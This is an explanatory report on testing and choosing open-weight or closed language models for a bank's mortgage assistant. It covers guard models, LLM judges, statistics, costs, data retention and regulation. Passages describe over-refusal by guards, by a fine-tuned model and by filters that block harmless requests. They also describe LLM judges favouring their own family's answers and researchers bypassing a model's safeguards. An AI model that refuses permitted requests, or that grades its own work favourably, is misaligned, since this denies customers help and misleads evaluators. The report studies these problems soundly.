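F1 = 2 × violations caught ÷ (2 × violations caught + false alarms + violations missed)

| Model | F1 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
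| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.7% | 0.8 seconds |
| DynaGuard 8B, no reasoning | 79.6% | 2.3 seconds |
| DynaGuard 8B, with reasoning | 79.4% | 6.7 seconds |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6% | 2.6 seconds |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard cases | 88.2% | 7.5 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, low reasoning | 86.7% | 8.1 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, high reasoning | 77.7% | 63.0 seconds |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.8% | 3.9 seconds |

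More reasoning always took longer and didn't always improve accuracy. Gemma 4 26B, a general open-weight model with no special training as a guard, scored highest. AdaGuard's own scores may be slightly too high, because the test data came from the same process as its training data.

A guard with an F1 of 89% can still raise many false alarms when harmful messages are rare. For example, a guard gets that score if it catches 89 of 100 harmful messages and wrongly flags 11 of 100 harmless ones. If 100 of the bank's 100,000 queries are harmful, this guard would catch 89 of them and block about 11,000 harmless queries. The real number should be far lower, because ordinary mortgage questions are probably much easier to clear than the harmless messages in a safety test. But even a false alarm rate of 1% would block about 1,000 harmless queries. The bank should measure this rate on its own chat logs.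 It could also send flagged messages to a slower, more accurate check instead of blocking them immediately.

The bank can hide some of the delay by checking the customer's message while the model writes its reply. But it can't finish checking the reply until the model has written it, so the customer has to wait for that check.

### FinRAG-12B

Fine-tuning can also make an assistant more careful. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that more than 40 financial institutions use to answer customers' questions, such as what the penalty is for paying off a mortgage early. The model has to cite the retrieved passages it relies on and say "I don't know" when they don't contain the answer.

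The developers started from Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B and trained it on 98,648 examples. Most pair a question and some passages with an answer that cites its source. In the examples built from company filings, they mixed the right passage with three to seven similar but irrelevant ones and varied its position, so that the model couldn't simply learn to cite the first. Another 17,795 examples came from real banking conversations, with passages that are on topic but don't answer the question, and the correct reply is "I don't know".

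Katerenchuk and colleagues give the share of unanswerable examples as 22%. That figure matches the ratio of unanswerable examples to the other examples, but unanswerable examples make up 18% of the total. The developers tried shares from 10% to 30% and found that the model declined too many questions it could have answered when the share was above 26%.

The order of training mattered even more. In one experiment, a model trained on all the data at once answered "I don't know" to 46.5% of the test questions, and only 39% of those refusals were correct. A model trained first to answer from documents and then on the banking conversations refused 13.2% of the questions, and 56% of its refusals were correct.

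The main comparison used 258 banking questions from three institutions. F1 here combines the share of answers that were correct with the share of answerable questions that got an answer.

| Model | Answer quality, 1–10 | Citation quality, 0–100 | F1 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinRAG-12B | 6.21 | 73.1 | 0.936 | 12.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 5.72 | 70.8 | 0.900 | 20.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, unmodified | 5.70 | 80.2 | 0.964 | 4.3% |

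FinRAG-12B beat GPT-4.1 on all three quality measures. Its advantage over the unmodified Gemma is less clear, since Gemma scored higher on citations and F1. The developers argue that Gemma got its citation score by citing many passages regardless of relevance. They also call GPT-4.1's refusal rate too high and Gemma's unsafe, but they don't report how many of the 258 questions had no answer, so the ideal rate is unknown.

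The answer-quality scores also need caution, because the developers used the same automatic judge, JudgeLM, to select some training examples and to grade the final answers, which may favour FinRAG-12B. FinRAG-12B again came first on a public set of 150 questions about company filings, with an F1 of 0.284 against 0.249 for Gemma and 0.238 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the study doesn't compare FinRAG-12B with any current frontier model.

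At a large American credit union, FinRAG-12B resolved 84.5% of queries without passing them to staff, compared with 77.4% for the older model it replaced. Customer satisfaction rose from 59.5% to 62.9%, but this difference could be due to chance. The resolution rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for a staff member.

The model's low cost makes it attractive for a bank with modest hardware. Training cost about $1,800. With its weights stored at 4 bits, the model fits on one graphics card and finishes a reply in 0.57 seconds. Every guard in the Capital One table took longer than that to check a message, though on different hardware. The developers estimate that each query costs about a tenth of a cent, compared with 2 to 5 cents for GPT-4.1.

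The paper reports no results for harmful requests or demographic bias. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" hasn't necessarily learned to refuse harmful requests, so it might still help a fraudster if the search returned a useful passage.

### Repeating the tests

The bank should repeat all three tests, for factual error, bias and content safety, whenever it changes the weights, documents, instructions or filters, because a change that improves one result can worsen another. In Paramkusham's study, finance data raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 43.4% to 45.6%, but the model also refused fewer harmful requests. The same data made Gemma 2 2B worse on both. The study's bias check used only 100 questions and could easily have missed a change of several points.

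Changes outside the model can also affect bias. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, adding text from a company's careers page was enough to create a gap between groups of candidates. A new guard could also introduce bias if it flagged messages that mention Islam more often than other messages.

It also helps to test after each step, not just at the end. Suppose harmful compliance is 6% with the original weights, 15% after fine-tuning, 18% with the document search and 5% once the guard is running. The final figure is slightly better than the first, but the model behind the guard is now three times as likely to help with a harmful request, such as forging a payslip, and customers will get its answers whenever the guard fails.

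## Scoring answers and testing whether a difference is real

Interpreting a harmful compliance rate of 5% requires knowing how the replies were graded and how many there were. Both matter in an early comparison from the data company Innodata, *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT for Factuality, Toxicity, Bias* (Nadeau, Kroutikov et al., 2024). The researchers gave 14 sets of prompts to eight models, two each from Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI, and concluded that OpenAI's were far ahead. The six open-weight models were small, with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

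They also calculated the score a program would get by giving the same reply to every prompt in a set. On the jailbreak, bias and finance sets, that reply was "Sorry, I cannot help". The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for the better of each company's two models.

| Test | Same reply every time | GPT | Llama 2 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
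| Naming the type of factual error | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Recognising unsolvable problems | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bias | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Finance | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Nearly all the prompts in the jailbreak set called for a refusal, so a program that refused everything would have outscored every model. Gemma mostly refused, so its 0.91 on that set is weak evidence of ability. GPT's 0.97 on unsolvable problems is much better evidence, because giving the same reply to every problem would score only 0.55.

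A bank can put its scores on a fairer scale by measuring how much of the available improvement over the constant reply each model achieves:

gain over baseline = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

GPT's gain is 0.93 on unsolvable problems and −0.13 on jailbreaks. Mistral's gain on unsolvable problems is 0.47. The bank should score its own stock refusal the same way as the two models and report the result beside theirs.

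Scores also depended on the format of the replies, because Innodata's scoring program compared each reply with an expected text. A correct answer lost marks if it was worded differently. Nadeau and colleagues report that this happened to Gemma often. It probably explains the score of 0.01 in the table, on a test where answering "Good" every time would have scored 0.86. Small models tend to follow formatting instructions less well, so this kind of scoring can make them look less truthful than they are.

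The bank should mark substance and format separately. If the assistant replies "eight thousand pounds" instead of "£8,000", the customer still has the right figure. The format mark matters only if another program has to read the number.

### Experts disagree too

Mortgage specialists are the obvious people to grade mortgage answers, but experts often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers to real questions from doctors. Physicians who rated the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on which quality they were rating.

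Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two of the bank's graders each pass 90% of replies, they would agree on 82% of them by chance, so an actual agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. The physicians' kappa, weighted to count near misses as partial agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities and 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify.

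At least two specialists should grade some of the same replies without knowing which model wrote them. If their agreement, measured by kappa, is low, the grading rule probably needs rewriting before anyone grades the rest.

Experts' grades are also worth checking for signs of careless grading. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, asked three physicians to grade replies and had to discard one physician's grades. That physician had called 5.8% of replies unsafe in one batch and 87.8% in another, and had given nearly identical explanations for 79 of the 90 replies in the second batch.

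### Language models as judges

Specialists can't grade tens of thousands of replies, so most large comparisons use an LLM judge. The judge receives the question, the reply, the grading rules and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score.

Medicine has the most evidence on how well LLM judges work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 whose agreement rates it compared, judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Judges did better on narrow tasks with explicit rules than on open-ended ones such as counselling. Agreement also depends heavily on the choice of expert standard. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

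Some recent results for LLM judges are encouraging. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93% agreement with physicians (kappa 0.85) on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an assistant at two Mayo Clinic sites. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), scores from a jury of several models matched those of the main expert panels more closely than a second human panel's scores did, although the second panel scored only 30 cases.

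A judge can score well overall and still be poor on one criterion. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) had two physicians and a panel of three LLM judges label 95 conversations in which a patient pressed the model for something. The physicians and the panel agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had given in. But the physicians labelled 5% and 11% of the conversations as "avoidance", a label the panel never used. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury's scores came within one point of clinicians' scores 93% of the time for conversational quality and 79% of the time for clinical safety, the lowest of six criteria. A bank should check its judge separately on invented fees, missing warnings and help with fraud.

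Using a stronger model as the judge doesn't reliably solve this. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as judges on five clinical tasks, and none matched the physicians' agreement with one another on all five. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians on 68% of replies, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, given the same rules, agreed on 30% and 28%.

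The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. On three tasks, the tuned model agreed with the physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. Putting example scores in the prompt instead gave inconsistent results. The tuned model runs on one graphics card, so a bank that copied the method could grade customers' conversations without sending them to another company.

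### Judges that prefer their own family

A comparison of a GPT model with an open-weight one may be unfair if another GPT model grades it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions, and then had all eight rank the answers to each question without names. They measured self-preference on each answer like this:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

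If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's bias is 2 places. All the judges rank the same answer, so writing well doesn't by itself give a model a high bias.

| Judge | Access | Rank bias, in places | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.97 | 99.4% |
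| Qwen3.5 122B | Open-weight | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open-weight | 0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The last column alone would be misleading, because Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above almost all the others, but the panel as a whole also ranked them first. The Qwen judges ranked their own answers low, but still higher than the other judges did.

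Hiding the names did not reduce the bias. On 200 of the questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The judges were presumably responding to familiar style or reasoning rather than to the names. They also tended to rank an answer 1.31 places higher if it was twice as long. Ansari and colleagues haven't finished their physician review, so nobody yet knows whose rankings were closer to the truth.

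The evidence on self-preference is mixed. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in three frontier judges across four tasks, but they used older models and rules written for particular cases, which may leave less room for a judge's own preferences. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 clearly favoured its own answers, which physicians ranked last on all five qualities. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found that removing the judge from a model's own provider changed which of four models looked least overconfident.

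This matters for open-weight models because OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed. The bank should use a judge from neither candidate's family, and ideally a second one from another family as a check. That may not remove the whole problem, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, whoever made them. Averaging several judges isn't a cure either. The combined ranking from three frontier judges in Feng and colleagues' study had almost no correlation with the physicians' ranking, although the judges generally agreed with them on the best tool. (That was OpenEvidence, whose maker supplied the questions and sent out the survey.)

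### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the bank wants to know how often a model's replies fail, for example by inventing a fee. The judge's sensitivity is the share of failing replies that it marks as failures. Its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. The failures it reports are a mixture of real ones and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

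Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. The paper counts a correct answer as "positive", so its two terms swap when the bank counts failures instead.

| | Model A | Model B |
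|---|---|---|
| Failure rate according to the judge | 12% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Corrected failure rate | 8.2% | 7.7% |

In this invented example, the judge misses more of model B's failures, perhaps because B writes its mistakes more smoothly. The correction shrinks the gap from 2 points to about half a point.

Specialists have to grade a sample of each model's replies to find the two error rates, and the size of that sample limits how precise the corrected rate can be. Suppose the judge graded 1,000 of model A's replies, and specialists had checked the judge on 100 failing and 100 acceptable ones. The usual margin on the raw 12% would be 2 points either way, but Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected 8.2% a 95% interval from about 3% to 13%.

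Most of that width comes from having only 100 acceptable replies. When most replies are acceptable, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. With 1,000 acceptable replies, the interval narrows to about 5% to 11%. The specialists' time is therefore better spent on acceptable replies than on looking for more failures.

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them to correct both models' scores can make the comparison less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology exam questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 12B's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

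The problem was the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1. This is the judge's Youden's J, which is 0 for a judge that guesses. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

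Another correction that Fiedler tested starts from the human grades:

estimated rate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the sample)

When the judge is poor, the weight λ falls towards zero, so the estimate approaches the experts' own figure. With this method, Gemma led by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Lee and colleagues warn that the method can give wrong results when the graded sample differs from the full test. The bank can reduce that risk by drawing the sample at random from each model's test replies.

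Published checks of a judge often cover answers from only one model. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95% agreement between its judge and trained annotators, but only on answers by GLM-5. This result supports GLM-5's scores much more strongly than those of other models.

A correction can also produce an impossible result. In his first study, Afrasyab measured how often four models gave overconfident medical answers, with and without an instruction to check for missing evidence. The rates were 49.3% without the instruction and 24.7% with it, as scored by the judge, GPT-5.4-nano. Compared with physicians' judgments, the judge had a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.55. With those values, the formula gives corrected rates of 8% and −37%. The judge's false-positive rate must have been lower on the main test than on the 66 replies the physicians used to measure it.

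Scoring by a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also showed that the instruction helped, but by 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Two physicians agreed with Claude on all 46 of the disputed replies that they could assess.

### How many questions the bank needs

Even with perfect grading, a small gap may be luck. Suppose one model truly fails on 5% of questions and the other on 3%, and the bank gives each model its own random set. The number of questions per model is roughly:

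n = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.02²

This comes to about 1,500 questions. The 7.85 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many questions.

Comparing two models on the same questions needs fewer questions to detect a difference, because some questions are hard for any model and that difficulty cancels out. The following results on 800 shared questions are invented.

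| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 746 | 14 |
| A fails | 30 | 10 |

Model A fails 40 questions, or 5%, and model B fails 24, or 3%. McNemar's test, which the bank also needs for its bias pairs, uses only the questions on which the two models differ:

statistic = (30 − 14)² ÷ (30 + 14) = 5.8

If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time (p = 0.016). Treating the same figures as two separate samples instead of pairs gives weaker evidence (p = 0.04). With this much overlap, the bank would need about 1,080 shared questions for 80% power. The cardiology study of retrieval also used paired tests.

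A small p-value means a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the judge scored the replies accurately. In Afrasyab's study, the reply with the instruction was better in 348 pairs and worse in 52, a split very unlikely to occur by chance. Yet the improvement shrank by nearly half when measured with the second judge's scores.

### When the test finds no failures

Suppose neither model invents a fee in 300 replies. A model that invented one in 1% of replies would still get through 300 without a failure about 5% of the time. A handy approximation for the highest plausible rate is:

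upper limit = 3 ÷ number of replies with no failures

If a model invents no fees in 300 test replies, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of invented fees is still about 1%. At that rate, 100,000 customer queries could produce 1,000 invented fees. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand at the same confidence level, the bank would need about 3,000 replies with no invented fees.

An LLM judge isn't enough to score the answers by itself. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 would wrongly flag about 15 of 300 perfect replies as failures. Specialists should review every reply the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes, since it may also miss failures.

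### Repeated runs and related questions

Asking each question several times shows how erratic a model is, but it doesn't create new questions. If the bank asks 300 questions five times each, it has 1,500 replies that are worth fewer than 1,500 separate ones:

effective number = replies ÷ (1 + (runs − 1) × correlation between runs)

If replies to the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,500 replies carry about as much information as 500 independent ones. If a model always gives the same answer to a given case, they carry only as much as 300. In Afrasyab's repeated runs, all five replies got the same safety label in 68% of cases, so a single run would have misrepresented quite a few cases.

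Related questions cause the same problem. Ten versions of the early-repayment question test one piece of knowledge, and a model that misreads the table of charges will fail all ten. In Afrasyab's second study, physicians had 50 replies to grade, but these came from only 33 different prompts.

The bootstrap handles both problems by resampling the results. The bank groups the results by underlying question, keeping both models' replies together. It then draws groups at random, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with, and recalculates the gap between the models. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps gives a 95% confidence interval.

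Testing many things at once makes false discoveries likely. If the bank compares two equally good models on 20 independent measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference at the 5% level. Holm's method guards against this. The bank sorts its p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold. The p-value of 0.016 above would count as significant if it were the bank's only comparison, but not if it were the smallest of four, because it would then have to be below 0.0125.

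Before the test, the bank should therefore decide which few comparisons matter most. It should check any other striking result with new questions.

### What a class average says about the next model

All these methods compare two particular models. Many published studies instead compare the average of a few open-weight models with the average of a few closed ones and draw a conclusion about the two classes. The sample size for that conclusion is the number of models.

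On AIR-Bench, the four closed models scored 0.11 higher on average than the four open-weight ones. If each group of four were a random sample of its class, a 95% interval for that gap would run from roughly −0.25 to +0.47. For the score of one more closed model, the same method gives a range covering the entire scale from 0 to 1. Testing with more prompts would measure these eight models more precisely but would hardly narrow either range, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the models.

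In practice the problem is worse, because researchers don't choose models at random and developers change their training between releases. Innodata tested two versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, and the older scored 0.87 on the jailbreak set while the newer scored 0.09. Part of that drop may be due to format, since a refusal in the wrong words could lose most of its marks, but the older version's score would still have been a poor predictor of the newer one's.

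## Choosing a model for regulated work

A bank chooses between specific assistants, each with its own model, filters, documents and host, so average scores for open-source and frontier models are of little use to it. The bank has to weigh its own test results alongside matters that no benchmark covers, such as where customers' data goes.

A safer procedure is to set limits, discard every option that breaches one, and then compare the rest on usefulness, cost and control. If each option were given a weighted total instead, a low price could make up for a tendency to draft forged payslips.

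The bank should write the limits down before anyone sees the results, because people who already favour one option will find reasons to loosen any limit it fails. If no option passes, the bank can give the assistant a narrower job or keep using staff.

### Limits and three options

The bank can reasonably use its existing service as a guide when setting limits. Suppose an audit of recorded calls shows that staff give a seriously wrong answer, such as a wrong repayment charge, in one call out of 200. The bank then sets the assistant's limit for serious errors at the same rate, 0.5%. It also allows the assistant to help with at most 5% of the requests it should refuse, and allows payment-plan offers to differ by at most 3 points between groups of customers.

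An option passes only if the 95% upper confidence limit on each measured rate is within the limit set for that rate. This guards against an option passing by luck on a small test. These results are invented and assume a test of 3,000 ordinary questions, 600 requests that the assistant should refuse and 2,000 counterfactual pairs. The upper confidence limits are in brackets.

| Measure | Limit | Closed frontier model | Large open-weight model, rented servers | Small fine-tuned model, own machines |
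|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 0.5% | 0.10% (0.26%) | 0.17% (0.35%) | 0.40% (0.65%) |
| Harmful compliance | 5% | 2.5% (3.8%) | 3.0% (4.4%) | 3.3% (4.8%) |
| Gap in payment-plan offers | 3 points | 0.5 (1.4) | 1.5 (2.5) | 0.5 (1.3) |

The small model made 12 serious errors in 3,000 answers. That rate is below the bank's limit, but the test can't rule out a true rate above it, so the bank rejects the model. Asking four times as many questions wouldn't have helped much, because at the same error rate the upper confidence bound would still be 0.51%. The model has to make fewer errors, and the bank would need new questions to retest it after improving it.

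The closed model made three serious errors and the large open-weight model made five, a difference too small to justify choosing one over the other. The open-weight model passed on bias, but 90 pairs favoured one group and 60 favoured the other. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split, so the bank should look for the cause before launch.

Some limits are yes-or-no conditions. Any outside company must agree not to train on customers' messages and to keep them in agreed countries. The bank must also be able to switch the assistant off within minutes and have a tested replacement. Suppose both remaining options meet these conditions.

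### What the remaining options cost

Suppose the bank gets 100,000 queries a month and each one that the assistant passes to staff costs £5. The closed model passes on 11% and the open-weight model 13%.

| Monthly cost | Closed frontier model | Large open-weight model, rented servers |
|---|---|---|
| Model or server charges | £6,000 | £29,000 |
| Engineers and filter upkeep | £8,000 | £16,000 |
| Queries passed to staff | £55,000 | £65,000 |
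| Total | £69,000 | £110,000 |

Staff time is the biggest cost under either option. The closed model costs 6p a query, but it resolves 2 percentage points more of the queries, which saves 10p a query in staff time. If that advantage is real, the open-weight model can't be cheaper at any volume, even with free servers.

If both models resolved the same share of queries, the bank would only have to weigh the closed model's charge of 6p a query against the open-weight model's extra fixed costs of £37,000 a month. The open-weight model would be cheaper above about 617,000 queries a month, if the same servers could handle them. The bank should therefore find out how certain the 2-point difference is before negotiating prices.

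The bank could also pay by the token for a shared copy of the open-weight model. At an invented price of 1p a query, server charges would fall from £29,000 to £1,000 and the total to £82,000. But the bank would lose the control over precision and version changes that it has with dedicated servers.

Many companies have found open-weight models cheaper. Gillin reports that these models' share of tokens passing through a gateway run by the software company Vercel rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Gillin also quotes the head of DevRev, which makes customer-support software, as saying that open-weight and frontier models were almost equally accurate on business tasks. However, DevRev wrote the benchmark behind that claim, and token traffic doesn't measure how many customers still needed help afterwards.

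### Where the data goes

If the bank uses a closed model, the customer's question, the retrieved passages and any account details go to the provider. If it runs an open model on rented servers, that data goes to the hosting company. To keep all of it in-house, the bank has to run the model on its own machines.

Providers of closed models commonly promise business customers not to train on their data and to delete it after a fixed period, and some offer not to keep it at all. These terms can differ between models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company required 30-day retention of customer data for that model so that it could study attempts to bypass its safeguards. A bank that had agreed to shorter retention for an older model would have had to review data retention again before using Fable 5.

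Courts can also override a provider's usual data retention practice. In 2025, an American judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered much of its API traffic but exempted customers with a zero-retention agreement.

Running a model on a bank's own machines isn't automatically safer than using a large provider. The provider may have better security staff, and the bank's logs can leak. One privacy risk that Zhou (2026) lists in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* is logs that hold sensitive prompts longer than authorised.

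The bank can reduce the problem by sending less personal data. The model needs the customer's £200,000 balance and the fact that she is in her second year to work out the early repayment charge, but it doesn't need her name or account number. Removing her name also removes a possible source of bias in the reply. Customers will still type personal details into their questions, and software that strips these out will miss some.

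### Versions, inspection and filters

A bank that holds a model's weights can keep a tested version for as long as it likes, but no provider will fix that version's faults, including any weakness to newly published jailbreaks. With a closed model, the bank should ask for a dated version and a contractual notice period long enough to repeat its tests.

Open weights also allow closer inspection. The bank can record how probable a refusal was, or edit the activations that track race, as Karvonen and Marks did. In *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, which covers models that extract data from medical records, Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026) count auditability and local control as the main strengths of open models. They consider proprietary models better at complex reasoning and at following required formats. A bank without engineers who can do this inspection work gains little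 from access to the weights, and it can test replies equally well with either kind of model.

Filters may be the strongest reason to choose a closed provider. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch, which no ordinary bank could do. But the safeguards it describes mainly target cyberattacks, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. A bank worried about forged payslips needs its own filter with either a closed or an open model, and with open weights it has to maintain every filter itself.

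### Losing access

Customers can lose access to a closed model within hours. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its statement, it received a US government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

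The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after it had stopped. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) gives the same dates. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The order affected customers the same way regardless of who was right.

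The restored service also had a new filter, which flagged harmless coding requests more often and passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. A mortgage question would rarely trigger the filter, but if one did, the customer would get an answer from a model that the bank might never have tested.

If the bank's assistant failed for 19 days, staff would handle about 56,000 queries that the closed model would have resolved, at a cost of about £280,000. A bank could avoid most of this by testing a second model against the same limits and giving it a small share of traffic. The second model should come from another company, although an older Claude model would have been enough in June.

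A model running on the bank's own machines would have kept working throughout. Rented servers offer less protection, because the host could drop the model, go out of business or receive a similar order. The bank could then run the model elsewhere if it had kept a copy of the weights and could find the hardware.

### Liability for a false answer

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

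In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

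The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a British court would apply its own law. But its reasoning doesn't depend on who built the chatbot or where it ran. If the mortgage assistant quotes a charge of £4,000 and the customer repays on that basis, she will complain to the bank, whether the model is open or closed.

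Under the reasonable-care standard, the bank has a practical reason to keep its test results, which could show that it checked the assistant properly. But they could also show that the bank knew about an error and launched anyway. The bank might recover some money from the provider of a closed model, though such contracts usually cap the provider's liability. The developer of a free, downloadable model typically accepts no liability.

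### Rules for banks

In April 2026, American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative AI, which includes language models, because the technology is new and changing quickly. A footnote leaves banks to work out suitable controls through their own risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adds in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

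The guidance's section on vendors is still a sensible basis for testing a closed service. Even when a vendor withholds its code, data and methods, the section recommends that the bank validate the product, monitor its results and document any customisation. Supervisors don't criticise a bank merely for breaching the guidance, but they can for unsafe practices or breaking the law.

In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI, including in customer service. Its main idea is that controls should increase with the consequences of failure rather than with technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. An assistant that quotes charges but can't move money would probably fall between the two.

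*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) points out that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Banks should still expect questions, since *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners already ask about vendor risk and kill switches in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own exam questions and risk tiers in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

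The imaginary bank is British, so its main duties come from the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty and the Equality Act 2010. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes giving them information they can understand and use. The Equality Act bars service providers from treating customers worse because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion. It also bars practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the firm can justify them. The Act contains no 3-point allowance for bias, so staying within the bank's own limit is not a defence.

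In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and its regulations require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A bank that let a model decide applications and give "Other" as the reason, as Mistral-7B often did in the mortgage audit, would breach that rule even if its approvals were fair.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act can apply to a British bank if people in the EU use its assistant. The Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it. A system that assesses a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but an assistant that only explains repayment charges isn't. Customers must still be able to tell that such an assistant is AI.

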